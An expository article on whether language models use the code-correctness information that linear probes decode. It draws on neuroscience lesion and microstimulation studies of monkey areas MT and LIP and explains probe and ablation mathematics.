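# Do code models use the correctness information that probes decode? Lesion tests from neuroscience applied to language models

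## Decodable information and used information

Large language models write computer programs, and many of those programs are wrong. Since about 2025, a number of studies have shown that a simple classifier, called a probe, can often predict which ones are wrong without running them. The probe's input is the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. It is much less clear whether the model uses this information itself, because researchers may be able to decode a signal that has no effect on the model's output. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode signals from brains, and they test such signals by silencing or stimulating the tissue that carries them. Researchers now run similar tests on language models by deleting or altering parts of the activations.

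Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, and recorded its activations after it had read each task but before it wrote any code. On tasks outside its training set, a probe fitted to these activations could predict whether the model's program would pass its tests. Given one task that the model later solved and one that it later failed, the probe ranked the solved task as more likely to pass about 88 per cent of the time. The model still wrote the programs, and 266 of the 444 failed. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report similar predictions for several other models, on mathematics as well as code.

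The experiment supports the claim that a researcher with access to the activations could have known the model was going to fail, but not the broader claim that the model itself knew.

### How a model writes a program

Qwen3-4B is a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in code a token might be "return", part of a variable name or a bracket. Each token starts out as a vector, in this model a list of 2,560 numbers, and goes through a stack of 36 layers. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, describe the residual stream as a running vector that each layer reads from and adds an update to. At any one token position:

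vector after the layer = vector before the layer + the layer's update

In each layer, the attention mechanism computes part of the update to a position's vector from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions. This is how the wording of the task affects the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the code begins. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Generating a 200-token program takes 200 rounds, and the program is not executed during any of them.

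Unit tests then run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for the sum of all odd elements in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because positions count from zero and the even positions hold 5 and 7. One candidate program loops over the odd positions by mistake and returns 1. CodeLlama 7B, an open code model from Meta, gave this program a higher probability than the correct one. The code is tidy and runs without an error, so only the test reveals the mistake. In this literature, "correct" therefore means "passes the tests", and a program can count as correct even if it has a bug that no test covers.

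The usual measure of a code model is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all its tests. Di Cicco's model had a pass@1 of 40 per cent.

### How a probe reads the activations

Training a probe takes a set of attempts with known outcomes. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, records the residual stream vector h there for each attempt, and labels the attempt pass or fail. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, use the simplest recipe, the difference of means:

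v = mean(h | pass) − mean(h | fail)

The vector v points from the average failing attempt to the average passing one in activation space. To score a new attempt, the researcher projects its activations onto v, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means that the attempt's activations resemble those of past passing attempts. Di Cicco and Silva and colleagues fit a logistic regression instead. That method adjusts the weights to minimise prediction errors, but its output still depends on a weighted sum of the activations, which is what makes a probe linear.

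A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost anything, so its score is meaningful only on tasks that it did not see in training. Silva and colleagues also retrained their probes on randomly shuffled labels. Performance fell to chance, as expected if the original probes had found information in the activations rather than just memorising the labels.

AUROC measures how well the scores separate passing attempts from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Three passes and two failures make six pass-failure pairs, and a probe that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Di Cicco's probe reached 0.881.

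That number may partly reflect task difficulty, since a probe could do well by detecting hard tasks without detecting anything about the program to come. Prompt length alone predicted success in Di Cicco's data with an AUROC of 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that prompt length could linearly predict, the probe still reached 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, but length is only one crude sign of difficulty. Within-problem AUROC is a stricter measure because it compares passing and failing attempts at the same task, so detecting that a task is hard doesn't help the probe. Di Cicco's main analysis could not use it because it had only one attempt per task.

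### Why decodability does not imply use

AUROC measures the probe's performance and pass@1 measures the model's, so a higher AUROC does not imply a higher pass@1. Even a perfect probe would have left Di Cicco's model at 40 per cent, because the probe's output went only to the researcher. The probe's accuracy also does not show whether other parts of the model used the same information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes. For example, suppose the residual stream held just two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 before every passing program and 0 before every failing one, and the later layers compute the next token from b alone. A probe on this model would find the direction (1, 0) and have an AUROC of 1.0, but setting a to zero in every run would not change the programs the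 model writes. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers, nobody can tell by inspection which directions the later layers use.

The information can even survive to the last step of the computation and still have no effect on the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model always outputs the first of two options, although the score of the second option determines the right answer exactly. Suppose the first option always scores 10, and the second scores 2 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. The right answer can be recovered from the second score, but the model never outputs the second option because the first always scores higher. Something similar happens in trained models. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), with about fifty possible answers, the model answered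 some trials incorrectly, and on those trials a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 74 per cent accuracy.

A probe may also have found a different property from the one it is labelled with. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give an example from grammar in *Beyond Decodability*. Many words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category, so a classifier that seems to read "noun" or "verb" from a language model may just be recognising words. Probes for correctness could be misread in the same way. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same activations to decode both how hard human students had found competition mathematics problems and how often the model solved them. These quantities are different, but they overlap enough that a probe trained on one could draw on the other.

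Even if the signal reaches the layers that choose the next token, it might predict an error without helping the model fix it. Miglani and colleagues point out that a direction that separates correct loop conditions from incorrect ones may not indicate which operator to change.

### Potential and actual information

Neuroscientists had this argument about brain scans before it reached language models. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a message needs a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. They describe information as a "difference that makes a difference to a receiver" and illustrate this with a thermostat. A temperature gauge sends current down a wire, and the heater stays on while the current flows. If the heater were rewired so that each pulse of current turned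 it on when it was off and off when it was on, the current in the wire could be identical but would do a different job, and no measurement of the wire alone would reveal the change.

Most decoding studies, they argue, implicitly treat the experimenter as the receiver. What the experimenter can decode is potential information, which becomes actual information only if other parts of the brain receive it. The visual cortex contains maps in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. An experimenter can use such a map to work out where an object is, but a neuron elsewhere in the brain has no obvious way to detect that two cells lie side by side. Researchers can reconstruct these maps in DF, a patient with brain damage who is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another.

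Averaging raises the same worry. Researchers often average scalp recordings of electrical activity over many trials, and de-Wit and colleagues note that the participant's brain has no access to that average. Similarly, when probing code models, Miglani and colleagues average the residual stream over all the response tokens before they apply the probe. No layer takes this averaged vector as input, although an attention mechanism could compute something close to it.

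Decoding can still be useful. de-Wit and colleagues accept that the experimenter is sometimes the proper receiver of the information, for instance when doctors scan a coma patient for signs of consciousness. Ribeiro and colleagues use their correctness direction this way. They generate several programs, score each one and keep the best, which raises pass@1 without running any tests. The method works whether or not the model uses the direction.

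### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the disputed claim that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that those patterns represent it. Ritchie and colleagues think the dictum is false, but they first make the best case for it that they can.

The case for treating decodable information as usable depends on the classifier being linear. Everyone agrees that a powerful enough decoder proves little. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), which brought the debate to machine learning, cites the problem of "decoding from the retina": the signals from the eye already contain everything the brain later extracts about a seen object, yet the retina does not recognise objects. Likewise, the text of a program and its task determine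 whether the program passes, so a decoder with enough computing power could work out correctness from the raw tokens. A linear classifier cannot do that much computation, because it only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is roughly what a neuron does. So if a linear classifier succeeds, the argument goes, the information must already be in a format that the next stage of the brain could read in one step.

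Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. The best evidence comes from regions whose function is well understood. Most neurons in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet classifiers decode motion more reliably from scans of V1 than from scans of MT. In one study, their accuracy was 86 per cent for V1 and 65 per cent for MT. Classifiers can also miss information that neurons carry. In a part of the monkey brain where single neurons distinguish individual faces, classifiers working from scans could not tell the faces apart.

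The format argument is stronger for transformers than for brains. The components of a transformer layer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, and every later layer has access to the whole vector at its position, whereas a neuron further along the visual pathway receives input from only a small patch of V1. The next layer could therefore pick up a direction that a linear probe can find. Whether it does depends on the model's weights, which training has already fixed, while the probe's weights are fitted separately for another purpose. Ivanova and colleagues also observe that most of the computation between layers is nonlinear, so the model may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

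A better defence of decoding connects it to behaviour. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people sorted shapes into categories while researchers scanned their brains. Two regions held decodable information about the category, but decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones in only one of them. That region is the more plausible source of the answers. Ritchie and colleagues want a tighter link, because a region can carry a signal that correlates with behaviour in a format that the rest of the brain doesn't use. They propose applying a psychological model of how people decide directly to the decoded patterns. Signal detection theory, for example, predicts that people respond faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two answers. In experiments, people did respond faster when their pattern of brain activity lay further from the classifier's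 boundary.

This is an improvement because the structure of the decoded pattern now has to predict something the classifier was never fitted to. It is still a correlation, and Ritchie and colleagues do not present it as sufficient. Code models need extra caution because when a probe predicts whether the model's own program will pass, its label is already a fact about the model's behaviour. A high AUROC therefore looks like the link to behaviour that Ritchie and colleagues ask for. Task difficulty could produce the same link even if no later layer uses the signal, so it takes an intervention to determine whether one does.

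### Use, necessity and sufficiency

A model *uses* information for a specified output if removing or altering that information changes the output in the way the information predicts.

A claim that a code model uses correctness information has to name the output it affects, because the model has several. It writes programs, and it can also give a verdict, a yes or no answer when someone asks whether a program is correct. A signal could affect the verdict and have no influence on the writing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion from the philosopher Harding, under which a system has to use the information to perform a particular task, and objects that tying representation to tasks makes the concept less general. That objection is fair for a theory of representation, but the loss seems small for correctness signals, since "the model uses correctness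 information" is too vague to test without a specified task.

The definition also applies only to the model in its current state. A developer might be able to train a model to use a signal that it does not currently use, but *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) stresses that this would not show that the model already uses it. The output must also change in the predicted way, because crude damage changes outputs too. If deleting a direction makes the model write gibberish, pass@1 will drop regardless of what the direction represented.

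Removing information tests whether it is necessary for an output, meaning that the output changes without it, while inserting information tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that the output follows when it is added. Information can meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose a model holds two copies of a correctness signal and answers "yes" if either is high. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so that copy is not necessary, but raising it when the model is given a broken program produces a "yes", so it is sufficient. Now suppose the model says "yes" only if the signal is high and the prompt asks for a verdict. Deleting the signal eliminates the "yes", so the signal is necessary, but raising it when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict does not produce a "yes", so it is not sufficient.

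Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is an example of a successful insertion. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the worry that the model itself might not use this information. The paper describes a test in which researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match.

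In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that decodes whether a statement is true. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, into thousands of component features and ranked them twice, once by how closely each feature lined up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to it. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Some of that gap arises because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, and it narrowed to 12 against 9 per cent when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.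 More tellingly, deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's own score far more than deleting the shared ones did, yet left most of the model's answers unchanged.

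## Inactivation experiments on decodable brain signals

Neuroscientists have tested the difference between decodable and used information most thoroughly in monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. Two areas of the monkey's brain carry signals that predict its answer. When experimenters silenced each area in turn, only the area with the weaker signal proved necessary for the task.

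### The random-dot task

In the task that Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, a monkey keeps its eyes on a point in the middle of a screen while dots flicker in a circular window to one side. Each dot lasts only a moment before another replaces it. Some replacements appear a fixed step away in one direction, say upwards, and the rest appear at random places. The percentage of dots that step together is the coherence of the display. At 100 per cent all the dots drift upwards, and at 0 per cent the display looks like television static. After a second or two the dots vanish, two targets light up, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of them. It gets a drink if it answers correctly.

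The experimenters vary the coherence from trial to trial, and the monkey's accuracy rises with coherence from 50 per cent, which is chance, to nearly 100 per cent. The monkey's threshold is the coherence at which it answers 82 per cent of trials correctly, so a lower threshold means it sees motion better. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, point out that the program picks new signal dots at every screen update. The monkey therefore cannot follow a single dot, and does best by pooling motion across the display and over time.

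Visual area MT was the obvious place to look for the signal behind these judgements, because more than 90 per cent of its neurons fire more for one direction of motion than for the opposite one. Neurons that prefer the same direction sit together in columns, and each patch of MT covers its own patch of the visual field. Newsome and colleagues recorded from 60 MT neurons during the task and calculated how well an observer could have judged the direction from one neuron's spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send to each other. For 76 per cent of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. One neuron had a threshold of 4.4 per cent coherence, compared with 6.1 per cent for the monkey. An observer could therefore decode the direction of motion from single neurons about as well as the monkey could report it.

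### Lesions and microstimulation in MT

Newsome and Paré (1988) tested whether the monkeys needed these neurons. They injected ibotenic acid, a toxin that kills neurons, into the part of MT that covered the location of the dots. The next day, the monkey's thresholds for dots there were three to eight times higher than before. Thresholds for dots on the other side of the visual field did not change, which rules out tiredness or a lack of thirst as the cause. The monkey could still judge the orientation of a faint, stationary pattern of stripes in the affected region, so it was not blind there.

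The injection had destroyed only two or three square millimetres of cortex, and with daily practice the monkey returned to its old thresholds within a week. In another monkey, the experimenters destroyed all of MT on one side, and the deficit was permanent, although smaller than in the first week. Newsome and colleagues conclude that pathways outside MT took over some of MT's function. If the experimenters had tested the first monkey only after it recovered, the lesion would have seemed to have no effect.

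A lesion also doesn't show what MT contributes. MT might only supply steady background excitation to another area that holds the direction signal. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) therefore altered the signal instead of removing it. On a random half of the trials, they passed a 10-microampere current through an electrode in one column of MT while the dots were on the screen. If the monkey's judgement depends on those neurons, exciting them should make it report their preferred direction more often. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed them towards the preferred direction. One of the larger effects was equivalent to making another 20 per cent of the dots move in that direction.

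Two further observations link the effect to the direction signal. In one session the electrode crossed between columns with opposite preferences, and stimulating sites a quarter of a millimetre apart biased the choices in opposite directions. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. Removing and altering the signal in MT both changed the monkeys' judgments of direction as expected from the information it carries, so the monkeys used the signal. Steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to a language model's activations, is the counterpart of the stimulation experiment.

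### Area LIP and choice probability

MT neurons encode the motion of the dots. Neuroscientists looked for the decision itself in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex that receives input from MT and its neighbours. An LIP neuron typically responds when a target appears in one part of the visual field and again when the monkey moves its eyes there, and many keep firing during the delay in between.

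According to Huk and Meister, MT neurons fire at a roughly constant rate while a monkey watches the dots. The firing rate of LIP neurons ramps up if the monkey is going to choose the target in their part of the visual field and ramps down if it is going to choose the other one. The ramps are steeper when the coherence is higher. When monkeys may answer as soon as they like, the ramps reach about the same level just before the eye movement. This closely matches the drift-diffusion model that psychologists had already proposed, in which a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a limit. Many researchers came to see LIP as the place where the brain adds up the evidence, but Huk and Meister warned that a correlate of a process does not reveal the computation behind it.

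The standard measure of such a correlate is choice probability. The experimenter takes trials on which the monkey saw exactly the same stimulus, often one with no net motion, and sorts them by the choice that followed. Then

choice probability = P(r₁ > r₂)

where r₁ is the neuron's spike count on a random trial that ended in the choice it favours, and r₂ is its count on a random trial that ended in the other choice. This is an AUROC with the monkey's choice as the label, and 0.5 again means no relationship. Keeping the stimulus fixed rules out differences in difficulty, as within-problem AUROC does for code.

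A neuron can have a high choice probability because it influences the decision, because other areas send it signals about the decision, or because its random fluctuations are correlated with those of neurons that do influence the decision. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises the possibility that signals from other areas explain the high choice probabilities in two areas that respond to an animal's own movement.

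### Silencing MT and LIP in the same monkeys

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area in turn. Instead of dots, the display showed 19 small striped patches, some of which drifted together in seven 150-millisecond pulses. As before, the monkeys reported the net direction with an eye movement. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP activity predicted the decision better.

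Katz and colleagues silenced an area by injecting muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter and temporarily stops nearby neurons from firing. They used 40 to 80 micrograms per session, averaging 56.4 micrograms in 7.4 microlitres of fluid, at the very high end of the doses used in earlier studies. They targeted the spots where they had found the most neurons with typical MT or LIP responses. In every session, recordings from electrodes a millimetre from the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing, and they estimate that the silenced region extended at least 2.5 millimetres in every direction.

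They described each session's choices with a logistic curve:

P(choosing the target on side A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

Here x is the motion strength, positive towards side A and negative away from it. The slope β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α is its bias, the motion strength at which it picks the two targets equally often. Silencing an area could flatten the curve, shift it sideways, or both.

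| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% (p = 0.002) | 3.7% (p = 0.16) |

An unbiased monkey with a sensitivity of 2 would answer correctly 88 per cent of the time when the motion has a strength of 1. Losing 68.5 per cent of its sensitivity, as after silencing MT, would lower its accuracy to 65 per cent. Losing 3.7 per cent, as after silencing LIP, would lower it to 87 per cent. Silencing LIP also had no detectable effect on bias. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of five or six percentage points for the LIP loss, so a loss of up to about 9 per cent would fit the data, but they rule out anything like the effect of silencing MT.

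In one control, Katz and colleagues moved the display to a part of the visual field that the silenced patch of MT did not cover, and the monkeys performed normally again. To check that the drug had an effect in LIP, they also gave the monkeys a free-choice task in every LIP session. Two targets flashed up, and after a delay the monkey could look at either one. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side of space from the injection about 9 per cent less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. The injections therefore did affect behaviour, so failed injections do not explain why silencing LIP had no detectable effect on motion judgements.

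Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, found a stronger version of the same bias. Free choices of the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP fell by 23 to 36 per cent when the monkeys chose with their eyes and by 11 to 12 per cent when they chose with a hand. Eye movements remained intact when there was only one target. Whether the monkey "uses LIP" therefore depends on which output the experimenter measures.

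Katz and colleagues also tested whether other brain areas had compensated for the loss of LIP. Accuracy did not drop and then recover within a session, and it showed no trend across sessions. In 13 sessions they tested the monkeys while the drug was still being infused, and again saw no change. In six more they put both targets on the side of space that the silenced LIP covered, so that the LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help, and performance still did not decline. They concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for judging motion and may reflect feedback from elsewhere or the effects of long training. They left open the possibility that LIP normally contributes alongside other areas that can support these judgments without it.

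### Compensation after silencing LIP

The main reply came six years later, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and had missed a deficit that faded. They trained two monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. They trained two others to look at whichever of two targets appeared first, one on the left and one on the right, up to 240 milliseconds apart.

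Jeurissen and colleagues first mapped the part of LIP where neurons keep firing while a monkey plans an eye movement. This region was 6 to 10 millimetres long and 3 to 7 millimetres deep, and they tried to silence as much of it as they could. They injected muscimol at four depths in three of the monkeys, typically 160 micrograms in 20 microlitres. That is nearly three times the average dose Katz and colleagues used, and Jeurissen and colleagues estimate that it silenced about one and a half times as much cortex. In the fourth monkey, they used a virus to give LIP neurons an engineered receptor that inhibits the cells when the animal receives the drug clozapine.

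They then looked separately at the first 100 trials after each injection. All four monkeys avoided the target opposite the silenced hemisphere, three in their first muscimol session and the fourth at a high dose of clozapine. Across the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys at first got only about 60 per cent of trials right when the correct answer was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other side. The bias then faded and had nearly gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next, even though the sessions were at least three days apart.

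The neurons had not recovered, since electrodes showed that they stayed silent for the whole session. When the experimenters offered two of the monkeys fruit on the left and right simultaneously at the end of the day, the animals still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. So the inactivation still affected the monkeys, but they had compensated for it in the task they had been practising. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which part of the brain took over. It could have been the rest of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere or areas further forward.

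Katz and colleagues checked accuracy over the course of each session and saw no early dip, so averaging over whole sessions probably did not hide an early deficit. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections in that study left enough of LIP working for the monkeys to compensate almost at once. One of their own sessions seems to support this, because an injection of 8 microlitres, close to the average in the earlier study, had no effect on behaviour. But that was the monkey's fourth session, when its bias was already shrinking. They also suggest that the drifting patches were so easy to see that the monkeys had little reason to add up evidence over time, in which case the task would have depended little on LIP.

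The two studies also disagree less than they seem to about what LIP does. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias against one side, while the effects on sensitivity differed from monkey to monkey. Katz and colleagues had seen a bias against the same side in free choices, where there was no evidence to weigh. A monkey that neglects one side of space would show this bias in both tasks, whether or not LIP adds up evidence about motion. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should produce a bias even if LIP does add up evidence, because LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both options. That may be right, but then both accounts predict a bias, and this experiment cannot distinguish them. It does show that LIP can influence these decisions, which the earlier study gave reason to doubt.

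A null result after silencing therefore shows only that the animal can do the task without the silenced tissue at the time of the test. The tissue may still contribute when nothing is silenced. As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity". A null result is stronger evidence if the experimenters silenced nearly all of the relevant neurons, began testing at once, examined the results trial by trial, and found that some other behaviour did change. A positive result can also mislead, because silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on it.

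### Choice signals that survive silencing

The experiments described so far tested whether an area matters to a decision. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, ask which part of an area's choice signal could matter. An electrode picks up the spikes of single neurons and also the local field potential, a fluctuating voltage that many cells produce together and that partly reflects the input arriving at the site. Muscimol stops the spikes but leaves much of the field potential, so the researchers could calculate choice probability from it at the same site before and after silencing.

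Hou and colleagues reanalysed 14 sessions from four monkeys. Two had judged moving dots while the experimenters recorded from MT and silenced it. The other two had judged whether a pattern was circular or radial, with recording and silencing in V4, a visual area involved in the perception of shape. In both areas silencing made the monkeys worse at the task. Because choice signals can vary with difficulty, Hou and colleagues compared trials on which the monkeys had performed about equally well before and after the injection. They then split the field potential into frequency bands:

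| Band | Choice probability before | After silencing | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma, 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 | causal |
| Low gamma, 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 | not causal |
| Alpha and beta, 5–30 Hz | varied between monkeys | varied between monkeys | partly reflects whether the last trial earned a reward |

The low-gamma result is the more secure of the two. A patch of cortex whose neurons have stopped firing cannot send anything to the rest of the brain, so a choice signal that persists there must come from elsewhere. The signal might be feedback from areas that make the decision, or noise shared with other areas that contribute to the decision.

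The evidence that the high-gamma signal is causal is weaker. High-gamma power closely follows local spiking, so stopping the spikes would remove any choice signal they carried, even one that had arrived through feedback. Hou and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with a causal role. They add that a linear decoder could still read the stimulus from the high-gamma signal after silencing, which suggests that the choice signal did not disappear just because the stimulus signal had. In V4 the decoder's accuracy hardly changed, from 63 per cent before silencing to 62 per cent after. In MT it fell from 57 to 52 per cent, which is so close to chance that it supports the argument very little.

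All the choice probabilities here are small, and the low-gamma signal, which remained after silencing, predicted choices as well as the high-gamma signal did. A decoder trained on the whole recording would have used both signals, and its accuracy would not have shown that they differed. The same could be true of a probe trained on a whole layer of a language model.

### Readout weights and correlated noise

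Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, work out mathematically how an area can predict choices well without contributing to them. Suppose the brain estimates some property of the stimulus, such as its direction, by taking a weighted sum of the responses of N neurons, measured from their baselines:

ŝ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

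The w's are the readout weights, and they determine how much each neuron contributes to the decision. When the same stimulus appears again and again, the responses still vary. Write σ_k for the standard deviation of neuron k and Σ for the matrix of covariances, so that Σ_kj measures how far neurons k and j fluctuate together. The choice correlation of neuron k, a close relative of choice probability, is the correlation between its response and the estimate ŝ while the stimulus stays the same:

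C_k = (w₁Σ_k1 + w₂Σ_k2 + … + w_NΣ_kN) / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

The square root in the denominator is the standard deviation of ŝ. The neuron's own weight appears in only one of the N terms in the numerator, so a neuron with zero weight will still correlate with the choice if it fluctuates together with neurons that have nonzero weights.

The same reasoning works for whole areas. Let areas x and y each produce an estimate that is right on average, and let the brain combine them as ŝ = a_x ŝ_x + a_y ŝ_y, with the weights a_x and a_y adding up to 1. Call the variances of the two estimates ε_xx and ε_yy, and their covariance ε_xy. Then the variance of the combined estimate is

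ε = a_x² ε_xx + 2a_x a_y ε_xy + a_y² ε_yy

The animal's threshold is ϑ = √ε, here defined as the difference between two stimuli that it can tell apart 68 per cent of the time. For a neuron in area y whose own threshold is ϑ_k, the choice correlation is approximately

C_k = β_y × ϑ/ϑ_k, where β_y = (a_y ε_yy + a_x ε_xy) / ε

and the formula for area x swaps the letters. If the brain weighted both areas optimally, β would be 1 in each.

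Now suppose that the brain reads only area x, so that a_x = 1 and a_y = 0. Let the variance of x's estimate be 4. Area y receives a copy of x's signal in which the random errors are 1.5 times as large, and adds some noise of its own, so that ε_xy = 6 and ε_yy = 16. The animal's threshold is √4 = 2. For neurons with an individual threshold of 10:

- in area x, β_x = 4/4 = 1, and the choice correlation is 1 × 2/10 = 0.2
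- in area y, β_y = 6/4 = 1.5, and the choice correlation is 1.5 × 2/10 = 0.3

The neurons in y predict the choice better than those in x, although the brain does not use them for the decision. Silencing y leaves the threshold at 2. Silencing x removes the only input to the decision, so the animal can only guess unless it learns to use y instead, in which case its threshold would be √16 = 4. Katz and colleagues found this pattern, with MT as x and LIP as y, although the example shows only that correlated noise could produce it.

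Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found, using data from another task, that silencing a brain area can give a null result even when the area's weight is not zero. Monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead, either from the motion of the platform they sat on or from moving images. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) had higher choice correlations than neurons in the visual area MSTd, but silencing MSTd raised the monkeys' thresholds and silencing VIP did not. When the platform moved, β was 1.11 for MSTd, not reliably different from the optimal value of 1, and 2.37 for VIP.

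Nobody had measured how the noise in these areas limits the information they carry, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues built two models with different assumptions about it. In the first, averaging over many neurons could remove most of the noise, but the brain reads the areas in a way that leaves much of it in. In the second, the noise looks exactly like a change in the stimulus, so averaging can't remove it. Both models reproduced the effects of silencing, but the relative weights on VIP and MSTd were very different. In the second model, the weight on MSTd was about 14 times the weight on VIP, which explains why silencing VIP did so little. In the first, VIP had slightly more weight than MSTd.

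The first model shows how that can happen. The variances were 15 for MSTd and 45 for VIP, the covariance was zero, and the ratio of the weights was 0.8, so the weights were about 0.44 for MSTd and 0.56 for VIP. The combined variance is then 0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45, or about 17, and the threshold is its square root, 4.1. The threshold is √15, or 3.9, with VIP silenced and √45, or 6.7, with MSTd silenced. VIP has more than half the weight in every estimate, but it is so noisy that the monkey does just as well without it.

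Measuring choice correlations in MSTd while VIP is silenced could tell the two models apart. If VIP has a large weight, the correlations should roughly double, because the decision would then depend on MSTd alone. If VIP has almost no weight, they should barely change.

The example also shows that overall accuracy can fail to reveal that a signal is used. In the first model, the estimates with and without VIP correlate at only about 0.4 when the stimulus stays the same. Silencing VIP would therefore change many decisions near the threshold, correcting some errors and introducing others, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Researchers can't check this by repeating exactly the same trial with a monkey, but they can run a language model on the same prompt with and without an ablation and compare the outputs one by one.

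## How to remove information from a language model

Deleting part of a language model's activations is far more precise than injecting muscimol into a monkey's brain. But even when a deletion stops the researcher's probe from decoding the information, the rest of the model can often still use it.

### Deleting a direction

Most software for running models lets a researcher attach a short function, a forward hook, to any layer. The hook receives the residual stream vector h as it leaves the layer, changes it, and passes the changed vector h' on to the next layer, which carries on as usual. To delete a single direction, the hook applies

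h' = h − (h·w)w

where w is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product h·w measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. With h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h·w is 2.6 and h' is (1.44, −1.08). The projection of h' onto w is zero, as it would be for any other h, so a probe that reads along w now gives every input the same score. Whatever lies at right angles to w stays as it was. To delete a subspace, the researcher describes it by several directions at right angles to one another and subtracts the projection onto each.

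A researcher can also edit the weights. Suppose a component computes its update to the residual stream with a matrix M. Replacing M with

M' = M − w(wᵀM)

leaves the update with no part along w. Doing this to every matrix that writes to the stream, and to the token embeddings and any constant terms, keeps w out of the stream altogether, which has the same effect as a hook at every layer and every position. The change is permanent and applies to all prompts, so it resembles the ibotenic acid lesions in MT, whereas a hook resembles muscimol. Hooks suit tests of use better, because the researcher can confine them to one layer or a few tokens and switch them off for the comparison run.

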